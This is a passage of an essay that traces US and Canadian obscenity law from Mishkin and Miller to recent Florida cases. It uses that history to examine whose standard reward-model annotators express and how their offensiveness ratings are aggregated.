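On the same day, in a case about Edward Mishkin's business in sadomasochistic and fetishist books, the court changed whose reaction counted. Mishkin argued that his books could not be obscene because they would disgust the average person rather than arouse him. The majority replied that material made for a particular sexual group should be judged by its appeal to that group's prurient interest. The court had adopted the average-person standard so that books would not be judged by their effect on the most susceptible readers, but under Mishkin's reading it would also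 have protected material the majority considered obscene.

In 1967 the justices gave up looking for a common test. Robert Redrup had sold two paperbacks at a New York newsstand. The court decided his case and two others in a short unsigned opinion that listed the justices' positions. Two thought the state could not suppress such material at all. One would allow it to act only against a narrow and clearly identifiable class of material. Others applied the three requirements from Memoirs, and another didn't accept social value as an independent requirement. The court then noted that the convictions failed under all of these views.

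It became routine for the justices to look at the material and each apply his own test. If at least five thought the Constitution protected it, the court reversed the conviction without explanation. Justices and their clerks gathered to watch the films. Jennifer Kinsley's *The Myth Revisited* (2026) cites an earlier scholar's count of 55 separate opinions in 13 obscenity decisions between 1957 and 1968, and 31 convictions reversed without any opinion between 1967 and 1973.

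The reversals freed the defendants but gave lower courts little guidance. Those courts had a growing collection of works marked "not obscene", with no indication of whether each was cleared because it wasn't arousing, wasn't offensive enough, or had some merit. A reward model learns from much the same kind of record, though with tens of thousands of examples rather than a few dozen.

### The Miller test

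The court found a majority again in June 1973, by five votes to four. Marvin Miller had posted illustrated brochures for sex books to people who hadn't asked for them, and a restaurant manager in California opened one with his mother beside him. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion set out the Miller test, which is still the law. To be obscene, a work has to satisfy all three parts, or prongs:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest.
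- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Burger dropped "utterly without redeeming social value" because it required prosecutors to prove a negative, which he thought was almost impossible at a criminal trial. "Serious" value is harder for the defence to show than some value. In exchange, the second prong protected publishers by requiring state law to list the conduct that could make a work obscene. If the law didn't mention the conduct a work depicted, the work couldn't be obscene, even if it disgusted the jury.

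The list helped less than Burger had hoped. A year later the court reversed the conviction of a cinema manager in Georgia who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film with Jack Nicholson. The jury had found the film obscene and the state's highest court had agreed. The justices watched it and held unanimously that it wasn't obscene under the new test, because nudity alone was not enough and the camera didn't show the actors' bodies during the sexual acts.

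The Supreme Court last changed the Miller test in 1987, in Pope v. Illinois. Two shop assistants in Rockford, Illinois, had sold magazines to police officers, and their juries had to decide whether ordinary adults in Illinois would see value in them. The Court held that jurors should instead consider whether a reasonable person would find serious value in a work, because its merit doesn't vary with its local popularity. After Pope, the first two prongs of the test depend on what people accept, while the third depends on what they would have reason to value. This is close to the difference between causing offence and warranting it, and the test uses both. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but doubted that anyone could assess literary or artistic value objectively, and wrote that there was no use litigating about taste.

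Kinsley reports that the Supreme Court hasn't changed the test since, but that isn't good evidence that the test works. The court hasn't reviewed a case in which the test was at issue, and lower courts still disagree about how to apply it to the internet.

### Brennan gives up

Brennan dissented in Miller and explained why in Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton, decided the same day. Two Atlanta cinemas had shown sex films to adults, with a plain entrance and a warning on the door. The majority held that Georgia could still act against them to protect the quality of life and "the tone of commerce" in its cities. Brennan, who had written Roth and Memoirs, now concluded that sixteen years of work on a definition had failed and that better wording would not fix the problem.

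He complained that judges couldn't describe obscenity in advance, though he didn't deny that it existed or that they might know it when they saw it. Every test relied on terms such as "prurient interest", "patent offensiveness" and "serious value", whose meaning depended on the experience and outlook of whoever applied them. He thought this caused three kinds of damage. Booksellers had no fair notice of what the law prohibited, since nobody could be sure a book was obscene until five justices had said so. Careful booksellers would then refuse lawful books as well. And the courts would have to go on examining books and films one at a time.

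Brennan considered the alternatives. A state could draw a clear line by banning every depiction of sex, but that would suppress a great deal of protected speech. Leaving the decision to juries, with little review, would make the results less predictable. He saw the Miller test as only a modest revision of Memoirs. A legislature can define a sexual act precisely, but the act alone doesn't make a description obscene, and the rest of the test was as vague as before. He thought some vagueness might be justified to protect children, or adults who had not agreed to see the material, but not to keep it from willing adults.

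Burger answered that most criminal laws have doubtful cases, and that these don't make a law too vague to enforce. The strength of that answer depends on how many cases are doubtful. The 31 reversals support Brennan up to a point, since in each a lower court had convicted someone for material that a majority of the justices thought was protected. But they were appeals, and people with hopeless cases are less likely to win a hearing, so the reversals can't show how often an ordinary bookseller would have been unsure. Brennan's argument about the effects of uncertainty is stronger. A seller who might go to prison will avoid books that come anywhere near the limit, so even a fairly narrow range of doubtful cases can keep many lawful books off the shelves.

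### A defence of recognition

Stewart joined Brennan's dissent. This fits with his earlier claim that he could recognise hard-core pornography, because he had not claimed that he could tell a publisher how to recognise it.

There is a good case for Stewart's original claim, which openly rested the decision on recognition. People recognise a friend's face, or hear that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical, without being able to state the rule they are using. They can be very reliable at it, and a rule written down afterwards usually does worse. A definition still depends on this ability, because somebody has to recognise that a particular scene is "patently offensive". The definition only breaks one act of recognition into two or three smaller ones.

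The defence needs evidence that the recognition is reliable. A judge should give the same verdict on the same film a year later, and several judges who watch it separately should mostly agree. In the Redrup years, justices with incompatible theories kept reaching the same result, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hugo Black and William Douglas voted to reverse every time on principle, without needing to look at the material, so until Black retired in 1971, a reversal needed only three other votes. The justices also agreed only on what was not obscene.

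Even perfectly reliable judgement would not answer Brennan's objection, because a cinema manager couldn't send Stewart the film before showing it. A reward model also recognises offensiveness without defining it, but it is better than a judge on this point because anyone with access can consult it beforehand, as often as they like. They would learn the score but not the reason for it, so they would have no reasoning to dispute if they thought the score was wrong.

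### Canada moves from tolerance to harm

Canadian law defined obscenity as the "undue exploitation of sex", and courts decided what was undue by a community standard of tolerance. The test was what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians watching, rather than what they would choose to watch themselves. This distinction is useful because people often tolerate things they dislike. An annotator who only picks the less offensive of two replies cannot show whether they would tolerate either one.

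In R v Butler (1992), the case of a man who sold and rented hard-core videos in Winnipeg, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the more harm a work might do, the less the community would tolerate it. The court defined harm mainly as predisposing people to antisocial behaviour, such as men's mistreatment of women. It sorted pornography into three groups. Explicit sex with violence would almost always be obscene. Explicit sex that was degrading or dehumanising might be obscene if the risk of harm was substantial. Other explicit sex generally would not be obscene unless children took part in making it. A work with a serious artistic purpose could still be lawful.

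The court admitted that research on whether pornography causes such harm was inconclusive, but held that Parliament could act on a reasonable fear of it. So the harm in Butler was partly a matter of judgement, and "degrading" is a thick concept, as open to disagreement as "offensive". Customs officers had wide discretion in making that judgement, and in 2000 the same court found that they had unfairly singled out the imports of Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver.

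R v Labaye (2005) removed community tolerance from the test. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a club in Montreal where members met for group sex on a private floor, behind a door with a coded lock. He was charged with indecency rather than obscenity, but Canadian courts had used similar standards for both. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for seven of the nine judges, thought the community standard had never been objective. In a diverse society it was unclear who "the community" was, and judges trying to work out what it would tolerate could easily fall back on their own views.

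Her replacement test has two steps. First, the prosecution must show that the conduct harms, or significantly risks harming, a value that the constitution or a similar fundamental law formally recognises. She gave three examples of such harm: confronting people with something that seriously interferes with their freedom, disposing others to antisocial behaviour, and physically or psychologically injuring those who take part. Second, the harm must be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. Labaye won because his club's members were willing adults, nobody else had to see them, and there was no evidence of harm.

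The first of McLachlin's examples would cover most of what happens on Feinberg's bus. Offence still mattered under her test, but it now depended on whether people could avoid the conduct rather than on how many disapproved of it. The change makes some disputes easier to settle, because a court can demand evidence of harm and acquit when there is none, but judges still have to decide how much harm society can bear. Two judges dissented in Labaye because they thought a community could legitimately enforce standards of decency without proof of harm.

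### Obscene for whom?

American courts kept the community standard, and most of their recent arguments have been about children. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep minors from seeing material that is lawful for adults. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025) it upheld a Texas law that requires many pornographic websites to check their users' ages. The majority restated the Miller test for minors, under which a work must appeal to their prurient interest, be patently offensive for them, and lack serious value for them. The same work can therefore be obscene for minors but not for adults. Kinsley reads the decision as leaving the law for adults unchanged.

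A 2023 Florida law went further and dropped most of the test. Parents could object to any school library book that "describes sexual conduct", and the school had to remove it within five school days while it considered the objection. Students could no longer find *On the Road* and *The Bluest Eye*. In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that this ban was unconstitutional. The ban took no account of a book's value as a whole, so one sentence could be enough to remove a novel. It was also unclear what counted as a description, and the judge wondered whether the law covered a book whose characters "spent the night together".

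The law had revived the half of Hicklin about isolated passages. A ban on "pornographic" books survived only because the judge read the word to mean material that failed the Miller test for minors. Florida appealed. At a hearing described in Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026), the state argued that choosing library books is government speech, and accepted that this argument would let it remove an award-winning book for a single sentence about sex. If the argument succeeds, the definition of obscenity will hardly matter in school libraries.

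A Florida law on live performances, passed in the same year, involves the other half of Hicklin, the most susceptible audience. The law makes it a crime to admit a child to a sexual performance that is patently offensive, and without serious value, "for the age of the child present". Hamburger Mary's, a restaurant with drag shows, cancelled its family shows and sued. In *HM Florida-ORL, LLC v. Governor of Florida* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the law by eight votes to five (News From The States, *Florida's no-children-at drag shows law upheld by federal appeals court*, 2026). The majority held that the law was neither too broad nor too vague to stand. It didn't decide whether any of the restaurant's shows were obscene.

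The restaurant mainly complained that it had to draw a different line for each child. The majority answered that a line between sixteen and seventeen is no vaguer than the accepted one between seventeen and eighteen, and that everyone can tell a five-year-old from a seventeen-year-old. It relied on Burger's reply to Brennan that doubtful cases at the margin don't make a law too vague. The majority also thought the age clause was generous, because a show could be lawful for older children even if it would be obscene for younger ones.

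Judge Robin Rosenbaum, dissenting, counted at least seventeen lines where earlier laws had drawn one, and wrote that such a law "offers nothing but margins". At the hearing, she had asked the state's lawyer for guidance on what suits each age, but he gave no specific criteria, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Drag Show Ban for Minors Meets Wary Eleventh Circuit* (2026). In its written argument, the state left juries to decide what is obscene for a seven-year-old but not for a six-year-old, or the reverse. A venue that guesses wrong can be fined $10,000 and lose its licence, and someone can be jailed for a year, even if the child had a convincing false identity card.

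Rosenbaum also disputed that the Florida law was generous. In 1990 the same court had upheld a Georgia law on displaying sexual material by reading it to permit anything with serious value for a reasonable seventeen-year-old. In effect, that reading based the limit on the most mature minors, whereas the Florida law bases it on the youngest child in the room, even for teenagers. She seems right, at least for audiences of mixed ages. The majority's argument works best when all the children are about the same age.

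Supporters of the law say that the public, like Stewart, can recognise obscenity on sight. *Split Eleventh Circuit Panel Enjoins Florida Obscenity Law*, a blog post from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, objects to an earlier ruling against the law, arguing that people "generally know the difference" between communicating ideas about sex in good faith and mindless conduct meant only to arouse. Rosenbaum's dissent includes an example that weakens this claim, because state officials misjudged what a performance showed. Before the law passed, Florida cited graphic depictions of "childbirth and/or abortion" in a complaint against a drag venue. The complaint seems to refer to an act in which an artist called Jimbo, in a white body suit with a padded stomach, opens a zip and pulls out slices of bologna sausage. The state's lawyer didn't try to defend the description in court.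 This is only one case, and officials can exaggerate in a complaint.

### What prosecutors now use the law for

The wording of the Miller test has hardly changed in fifty years, but different kinds of people now go to prison under it. Kinsley surveyed prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of pornography for adults had disappeared. Her figures add up to about 84 federal charges between 2015 and 2023. There were 309 indictments between 1996 and 2006. The recent federal cases involved children, and prosecutors often added the obscenity charge to a child pornography charge.

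State prosecutors used to bring obscenity cases against shops. Kinsley finds more recent cases against individuals, such as a man in North Carolina who shared photographs of himself and his former girlfriend having sex, and a man in Ohio who emailed sexual images of himself to three colleagues. She sees a shift from protecting public morality to protecting identifiable victims, who either appeared in the material without consent or had to look at it.

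Evidence on state prosecutions is limited. No national register exists, so Kinsley searched legal databases and publications and asked defence lawyers. Excluding cases involving minors, she found sixteen, two of them about breaches of probation. Her earlier survey had found 25 over fifteen years, so the annual number has barely changed, though a few unreported cases against shops could alter that finding. The federal trend is clearer, but it may not last. Kinsley points out that Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, calls for a ban on all pornography, and that similar campaigns accompanied past bursts of prosecution.

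If the shift is real, American prosecutors have moved some way towards the position Canadian judges wrote into law in Labaye, and towards Brennan's 1973 view that obscenity law should only protect children and unwilling viewers. The American definition of obscenity has not changed, however, and none of its three prongs mentions consent. The jury in a case like the one in North Carolina has to decide whether the photographs appeal to prurient interest, are patently offensive and have serious value, and it could give the same answers even if the woman had agreed to everything.

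## Whose standard the score expresses

Jurors in American obscenity trials have had to apply "community standards" since 1957, but the Supreme Court didn't say at the time which community it meant. Albert (2023) recounts in *Imagine a Community* that some courts took it to mean the whole country and others somewhere more local. Some commentators thought the important word was "contemporary", since they saw what Learned Hand called the compromise between candour and shame as changing over time rather than from place to place.

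A reward model's score similarly doesn't show whose standard it reflects. If the joke about the brother's weight gets a low score, the standard may be the developer's, the annotators' own, or the annotators' guess at what everyone else thinks.

### From the nation to the jury room

In *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, the 1964 U.S. Supreme Court case about the cinema manager, Brennan argued that jurors should apply national standards, not those of the place where the case arose. Only one other justice, Arthur Goldberg, joined his opinion, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

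The majority in Miller rejected a national standard nine years later. Burger thought the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for a single formula to cover all fifty states, and he left the standard to each jury as a question of fact. This spared jurors from estimating the views of people thousands of miles away, but it made the protection of speech depend on location. Albert quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's objection that tastes vary and legislatures can respond with different laws, but a constitutional right isn't normally weaker in one place than in another.

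A local standard still needs a boundary, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to draw one in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). William Hamling and others had mailed brochures with sexual pictures to advertise an illustrated edition of a government commission's report on obscenity. The court held that the trial judge didn't have to tell jurors exactly where their community began and ended, and that the prosecution didn't need expert witnesses. Jurors could draw on their own knowledge of what the average person in their area thought.

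### One version for every place

Brennan dissented in Hamling because he expected national distributors to resort to "debilitating self-censorship". They couldn't find out the standards of every community their material might reach, and defending a case in a remote town would be expensive even if they won. He predicted that readers everywhere would therefore get only what the strictest communities allowed.

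Even a low risk in each place might have this effect. Suppose prosecutors in 50 communities bring cases over the same magazine, and each jury has a 2% chance of convicting. If the juries decide independently, the chance of at least one conviction is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A publisher could reduce the risk by not sending the magazine to strict places, but only if he knew which places those were.

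The court nevertheless kept this burden on the sender. In 1989 it ruled against Sable, a company that sold recorded sexual messages by telephone across the country. The majority suggested that Sable could hire operators to find out where callers were, or arrange for the telephone company to block calls from some areas.

Website owners had even less control over who saw their material. In Ashcroft v. ACLU (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal law meant to protect children from sexual material online wasn't unconstitutional merely because it relied on local standards, but several justices doubted that such standards should apply to the web. Sandra Day O'Connor preferred a national standard because website owners couldn't choose where their readers lived. Stephen Breyer thought Congress had intended one. He wrote, in words quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia, that local standards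 would give "the most puritan of communities" a "heckler's Internet veto affecting the rest of the nation". John Paul Stevens, dissenting, argued that community standards had once protected speakers but worked against them on the internet.

Lower courts drew opposite conclusions from these opinions. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the case of Jeffrey Kilbride and James Schaffer, who had sent obscene spam. It held that courts must apply a national standard to obscenity on the internet, including email, because enough justices had favoured one or seen the need for it. It still upheld both convictions. Albert thinks the court probably misread Ashcroft. A year later, in the case of a pornographer known as Max Hardcore, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading and accepted the standard of the Middle District of Florida. The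 Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement.

By then federal prosecutors were losing interest in pornography made by and for adults, and Albert argues that payment companies had become the more important regulators. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and the firms that handle payments for pornography sites, have rules about what those sites can sell. Producers receive lists of forbidden words and content, which can cover hypnosis, the appearance of drunkenness and how many fingers a performer may use. Mastercard's rules use two phrases from the Miller test, "patently offensive" and "serious artistic value", but don't refer to local law or community standards. Albert calls the result a "multinational" standard, in the sense of a multinational corporation. In practice, communities can be stricter than the card companies but not more permissive.

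This is only partly what Brennan predicted. He expected publishers to censor themselves because they feared distant juries, whereas some of the payment rules refer to the companies' own reputations. Albert documents the rules but doesn't measure how much lawful material they keep off the market. Still, producers in every community now follow much the same limits, and they can't argue their case to a jury or dispute a written judgment.

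A developer that trains one language model for users everywhere is in a similar position to Brennan's distributor. A reward model tends to follow the majority of its annotators, so training doesn't automatically adopt the strictest standard. But the developer may worry more about complaints from the strictest market than about needlessly cautious answers for users elsewhere. It can then write that market's limits into the annotation guidelines, and users won't be able to tell from the score alone that it did.

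### What people in Memphis accepted

If jurors can rely on their own sense of the community, it matters whether that sense is accurate. In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues tried to measure opinion directly for the 1990 federal trial in Memphis of a theatre company charged over three sex videos. The trial court wouldn't define the community, so the researchers chose the five counties that jurors would come from.

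The researchers recruited adults by dialling random telephone numbers. Of the 496 people who completed the first interview, 227 agreed to take part after learning that they might see an X-rated film, and 123 did. The researchers randomly assigned 75 of them to watch one of the three videos, 25 to watch a compilation of violence against women from slasher films, and 23 to watch an ordinary film. Before and after viewing, participants reported whether they found it acceptable for adults to see such material if they wanted to, and whether their community tolerated this.

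After watching the charged videos, 77% of viewers found it acceptable for adults to obtain them, and 73% thought the community tolerated this. Acceptance of adults obtaining slasher films, which were legal and widely available in video shops, fell from 79% before viewing to 58% afterwards, and acceptance of the violent scenes fell from 75% to 50%. Yet 87% still thought the community tolerated other adults obtaining these films. Linz and colleagues conclude that the law was "wrong" about the community, because prosecutors pursued films that most people accepted and obscenity law didn't cover films that many people rejected.

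The Memphis residents did have limits. The researchers asked those who had seen the sex videos to imagine that they also contained bondage and simulated rape, and then that they contained children. The average rating of the scenes, on an eight-point scale from acceptable to unacceptable, rose from 3.9 to 5.5 and then to 7.3. But their answers about whether the video would appeal to any "unhealthy, shameful, or morbid" interest of their own hardly changed. That question closely follows the first prong of the Miller test. It may be a poor measure of prurience, since few people will admit to a shameful interest, and those repelled by a scene may truthfully deny having one.

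There are good reasons for caution about the percentages. The theatre company paid for the study through its lawyers, one of whom is a co-author, and the slasher result comes from only 25 viewers. The volunteers were also more tolerant than their neighbours. Before they saw the charged videos, 81% of them found it acceptable for adults to obtain sexually explicit videos and magazines, compared with 57% of the 478 residents in a separate telephone survey. Linz and colleagues estimated how the people who refused to watch any film would have answered. Under their moderate assumptions, acceptance was between 55% and 85%, and under extreme ones it could have been as low as 40%. A modest majority probably accepted the videos, but the study doesn't establish that the margin was more than three to one, as it was among the volunteers.

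An earlier study by the same group found that people in and around Charlotte, North Carolina, thought their community was less tolerant than they were. There had been well-publicised arrests and convictions there over the previous two years, and the researchers suggested that residents had inferred their neighbours' views from the prosecutors' behaviour. If so, prosecutions help to create the intolerance that jurors later report. This explanation is plausible, but the Memphis results don't clearly support it, because people there accepted the sex videos about as much as they thought their community tolerated them. The questions also used "acceptable" for the respondent and "tolerated" for the community, so the wording could partly explain a difference between the answers. Proctor (1990), in *Research Design to Estimate Offensiveness of Pornographic Material in a Community*, reviewed survey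 evidence from a Charlotte-area court case and found it informative about local views in general, but short of proof.

The slasher film example shows how much a question's wording can matter. Asking viewers for their own opinion would have revealed division, while asking them about the community would have revealed broad tolerance. An annotator given only the question "Is this reply offensive?" could answer for themselves or for the community.

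### Three jobs for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might follow an annotator's judgement. Suppose the developer thinks the joke about the brother's weight is harmless, but most annotators call it offensive.

When annotators disagree with the developer about a reply, how the developer should respond depends on the annotators' role. If they are there to apply the developer's own judgement to thousands of replies it has no time to read, they have made a mistake, and the developer can overrule them. If they are there to provide evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks, their disagreement gives the developer a reason to change its mind. If they have authority to decide, as representatives of the people the system affects, the developer has a reason to change the system even if they haven't persuaded it.

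Each role calls for a different annotation process. The table follows Coyne's recommendations and splits the evidence role by what the annotations are evidence of.

| Annotators' role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's view | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the developer's own answers, or with each other | Take the majority and treat dissent as noise |
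| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this is true?" | Compare annotators with each other | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence of a community's view | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't use agreement or the developer's answers as a test | Keep the proportion who say yes |
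| Authority | A random, representative group | "Is this offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it?" | Don't use agreement or the developer's answers as a test | Decide what is fair, with majority rule as one starting point |

Agreement is a good sign when annotators are trying to find the same answer. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But when a developer wants to know how a population divides, disagreement is part of the answer. If 60% of a community would find a joke offensive, a pool of annotators who all agreed would not represent that community.

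Authority is the most surprising of the roles, and Coyne accepts that a single annotator has none. A group might acquire it if its members are randomly chosen and representative, and if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that the company hires the annotators, writes their questions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them act independently. The comparison works only if the company does the same. If it can repeat the exercise whenever it dislikes the result, the annotators are only giving it advice.

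Some combinations make sense. If a developer wants to follow whatever the community thinks, annotators who report the community's view are also extending the developer's. Evidence and authority can also be combined. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because they tend to be right and because their members are randomly chosen. But a developer can't consistently give annotators authority while removing those who disagree with it.

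Officially, jurors in an obscenity trial give evidence about what the average person in their area thinks. But under Hamling nobody has to check their answer, and they can ignore any opinion poll the defence produces, so in practice they have something close to authority over the standard. That authority would be easier to defend if the court had openly asked them what their community should allow.

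### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in their InstructGPT paper that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences and, through them, OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring contractors, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a flexible cut-off. This was a sensible way to extend the researchers' judgement, but it means that the contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, had already been selected for agreeing with the researchers. An unscreened group might have disagreed more.

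Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, took nearly the opposite approach. They wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean" but to test training methods. They didn't select crowdworkers for agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They looked mainly for sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, and hoped that "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classifies this as evidence. That is debatable, because a team that only wants to test a training method can use any reasonably consistent set of choices without believing that the crowd knows what is harmful. The uncertainty matters once someone deploys a model trained on those choices, because Bai and colleagues don't explain why users should accept the crowd's standard.

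Coyne describes three ways a project can confuse the roles. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. Coyne's example from Anthropic is a Slack channel where the team discussed difficult cases with crowdworkers and so mixed its own judgements into theirs. Coyne also criticises OpenAI for asking applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, because this seems to seek independent knowledge from people hired to reproduce the researchers' views. That criticism seems too strong. If the researchers wanted to catch whatever would offend those groups, they needed annotators who could recognise it, and Coyne allows for this kind of combination elsewhere.

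Fragmentation happens when the instructions are unclear and annotators choose different roles. OpenAI told contractors to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify by whose standard. Suppose 100 annotators judge the joke about the brother's weight. Forty consider what the company would want, and all pass the joke. Thirty report their own reactions, and 15 object. The other 30 estimate public opinion, and 20 object because they conclude that most people would. The resulting 35% objection rate doesn't measure the company's policy, the annotators' feelings or public opinion.

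Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but vagueness, missing context or carelessness could produce the same level of disagreement. A developer could test Coyne's suggestion by giving randomly chosen annotators differently worded questions about the same replies. If agreement rose sharply when the question named a standard, unclear instructions would explain much of the disagreement.

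The last failure, misattribution, occurs when a developer misdescribes the process. A company might present a model's behaviour as the public's choice after selecting annotators who shared its own views. The public would then seem partly responsible for a harmful reply, although the company had kept control. OpenAI avoids this fault in its 2022 statement by saying plainly whose preferences it used. Albert makes a similar complaint about obscenity law and the rules of social networks, arguing that the word "community" shielded unpredictable and unaccountable decisions.

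The same confusion can arise when a language model does the judging. In Constitutional AI, the principles reflect the judgement of the people who choose them. But the model that decides whether a joke is "demeaning" relies on what it learned about the word from a vast amount of text, and nobody selected the writers of that text to represent anyone. Anthropic and its partners later tried Collective Constitutional AI, a version that used principles chosen by an outside group. Members of the public had a say in the wording, but a model still had to interpret it.

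### Which role suits offensiveness?

Coyne says developers can impose their own view on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited, because the chatbot is their product. Coyne recommends giving annotators authority over whether a model takes sides in political controversies. For offensiveness, Coyne recommends using evidence of what the community thinks, arguing that offensiveness depends only on a community's beliefs.

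A survey of a community is better at identifying texts that cause offence than texts that warrant it, because it would reproduce the community's prejudices, as the measure proposed by Berezin and colleagues does. Albert finds a similar problem in obscenity law, where the Supreme Court has contrasted a "shameful or morbid" interest in sex with a "normal, healthy" one. The majority decides what counts as normal, and as late as the 1990s state courts found films of sex between men obscene when similar films of men and women probably would not have been.

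One alternative is to ask what a reasonable person would think, as courts have done since 1987 when judging a work's value. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes this as a general goal for AI systems and stresses that the reasonable person isn't the average person. The average person occasionally texts while driving, for example, which a reasonable person wouldn't do. By the same reasoning, a joke could be unreasonable even in a town where most people laugh at it, so annotators can't establish what is reasonable just by voting.

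To gather evidence of a community's view, the developer also has to choose the community, and a chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries. The developer could survey all of those countries, only the country where it is based, or only the people a reply is about. Coyne's scheme makes this choice visible, because a developer who asks whether "most people" would be offended has to say which people, but it doesn't determine which group to survey.

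### Who is in the pool

The choice of annotators matters more when people differ in what they find offensive. The experiment by Wiegand and colleagues suggests that values can make a large difference, at least on controversial topics, since liberals and Christians objected to different sentences. But a developer recruiting annotators is more likely to know their age, sex and race than their values, and these may not be good substitutes.

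Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, tested how well different facts about annotators predict their ratings. They used an existing dataset of comments that people in the United States and Canada had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five raters, and each rater had judged 20 comments. The researchers gave several prediction systems the comment and some combination of three kinds of information about the rater:

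- Demographics, which included race, gender, education, parenthood and whether the person was LGBT, but also political outlook and the importance of religion.
- Survey answers about which online forums the person used, whether they had seen toxic content, and whether they thought it was a problem.
- The person's ratings of other comments.

The figures below are the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. They come from Mistral, a language model that made predictions from a written prompt, and from the study's most accurate system, which the researchers trained on numerical representations of the same information.

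| Information besides the comment | Mistral | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Survey answers and past ratings | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Facts about the rater improved the predictions, which is evidence that disagreement wasn't just random error. But once Mistral had the other information, demographics improved its predictions by only 0.01, and two other systems gained equally little. The most accurate system gained 0.08, but part of that gain may only have made up for an earlier loss in accuracy, when survey answers were added to past ratings.

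Jaggi and colleagues also had a model guess each rater's demographics from the other information. The guesses were often wrong, but using them worked nearly as well as using the true demographics in three of the four systems. The researchers conclude that individual preferences may explain some differences of opinion better than demographic trends do. Of two other teams they cite, one found no strong evidence that demographics help predict ratings and the other found only modest gains. A drawback is that harmless-looking survey questions can reveal things that annotators chose not to disclose.

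Despite these results, a developer still has to consider who is in the pool, because a trait that only weakly predicts individual ratings can change the majority's verdict on close cases. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a joke offensive. Knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their answer, since the better guess is right only 55% of the time. But a majority vote in a pool drawn from the first group would probably label the joke offensive, while a vote in a pool from the second probably wouldn't.

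Coyne adds that the right mix of annotators depends on their task. A developer needs a proportional sample of a population to learn what it thinks, but needs a wide range of annotators to find out how a reply might hurt people. That range has to include members of groups too small to appear in a proportional sample, because outsiders may not notice the harm. Few datasets have either mix, because annotation is expensive and developers rely heavily on crowdworkers.

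Even a pool with the right demographic mix may have unusual opinions. The Memphis volunteers were somewhat younger than respondents to the larger telephone survey, but didn't differ significantly from them in race, sex or education. Yet they were far more likely to find sexually explicit material acceptable, and only 25% called themselves very religious, compared with 40% in the telephone survey. They were willing to spend an evening watching whatever the researchers chose, and annotators who accept work that involves reading offensive text have selected themselves in much the same way. A developer who balances annotators by age, sex and race won't necessarily correct for that self-selection.

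## Combining many people's judgements into one score

Suppose a developer asks its annotators to rate how offensive each joke in a toast is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Everyone gives the joke about the brother's taste in music a 2. Three quarters of the annotators give the joke about his weight a 1, and the other quarter give it a 5. Both jokes have an average rating of 2, although the first slightly bothers everyone and the second badly offends a quarter of the annotators.

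Other ways of combining the ratings would give the jokes different scores, but which joke scores worse depends on the method. The most common rating is 2 for the music joke and 1 for the weight joke, so a developer who uses it will treat the weight joke as milder. A developer who looks only at the most offended tenth of annotators will find a 2 for the music joke and a 5 for the weight joke, and will treat the weight joke as worse. A method that turns many people's judgements into one is called an aggregation rule.

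Even the tie depends on assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on people's ratings of replies. For one training method, they converted the five levels of a toxicity scale into rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With those rewards, the same ratings give the music joke 0.8 and the weight joke 0.75, so the music joke comes out ahead.

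Most reward models learn from comparisons, which break the tie the other way. If the developer asks which joke is less offensive, the three quarters of people who gave the weight joke a 1 will pick it, and the rest will pick the music joke. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the weight joke 1.1 higher. The people who gave it a 5 have no more influence than if they had given it a 3.

### Three replies and two groups

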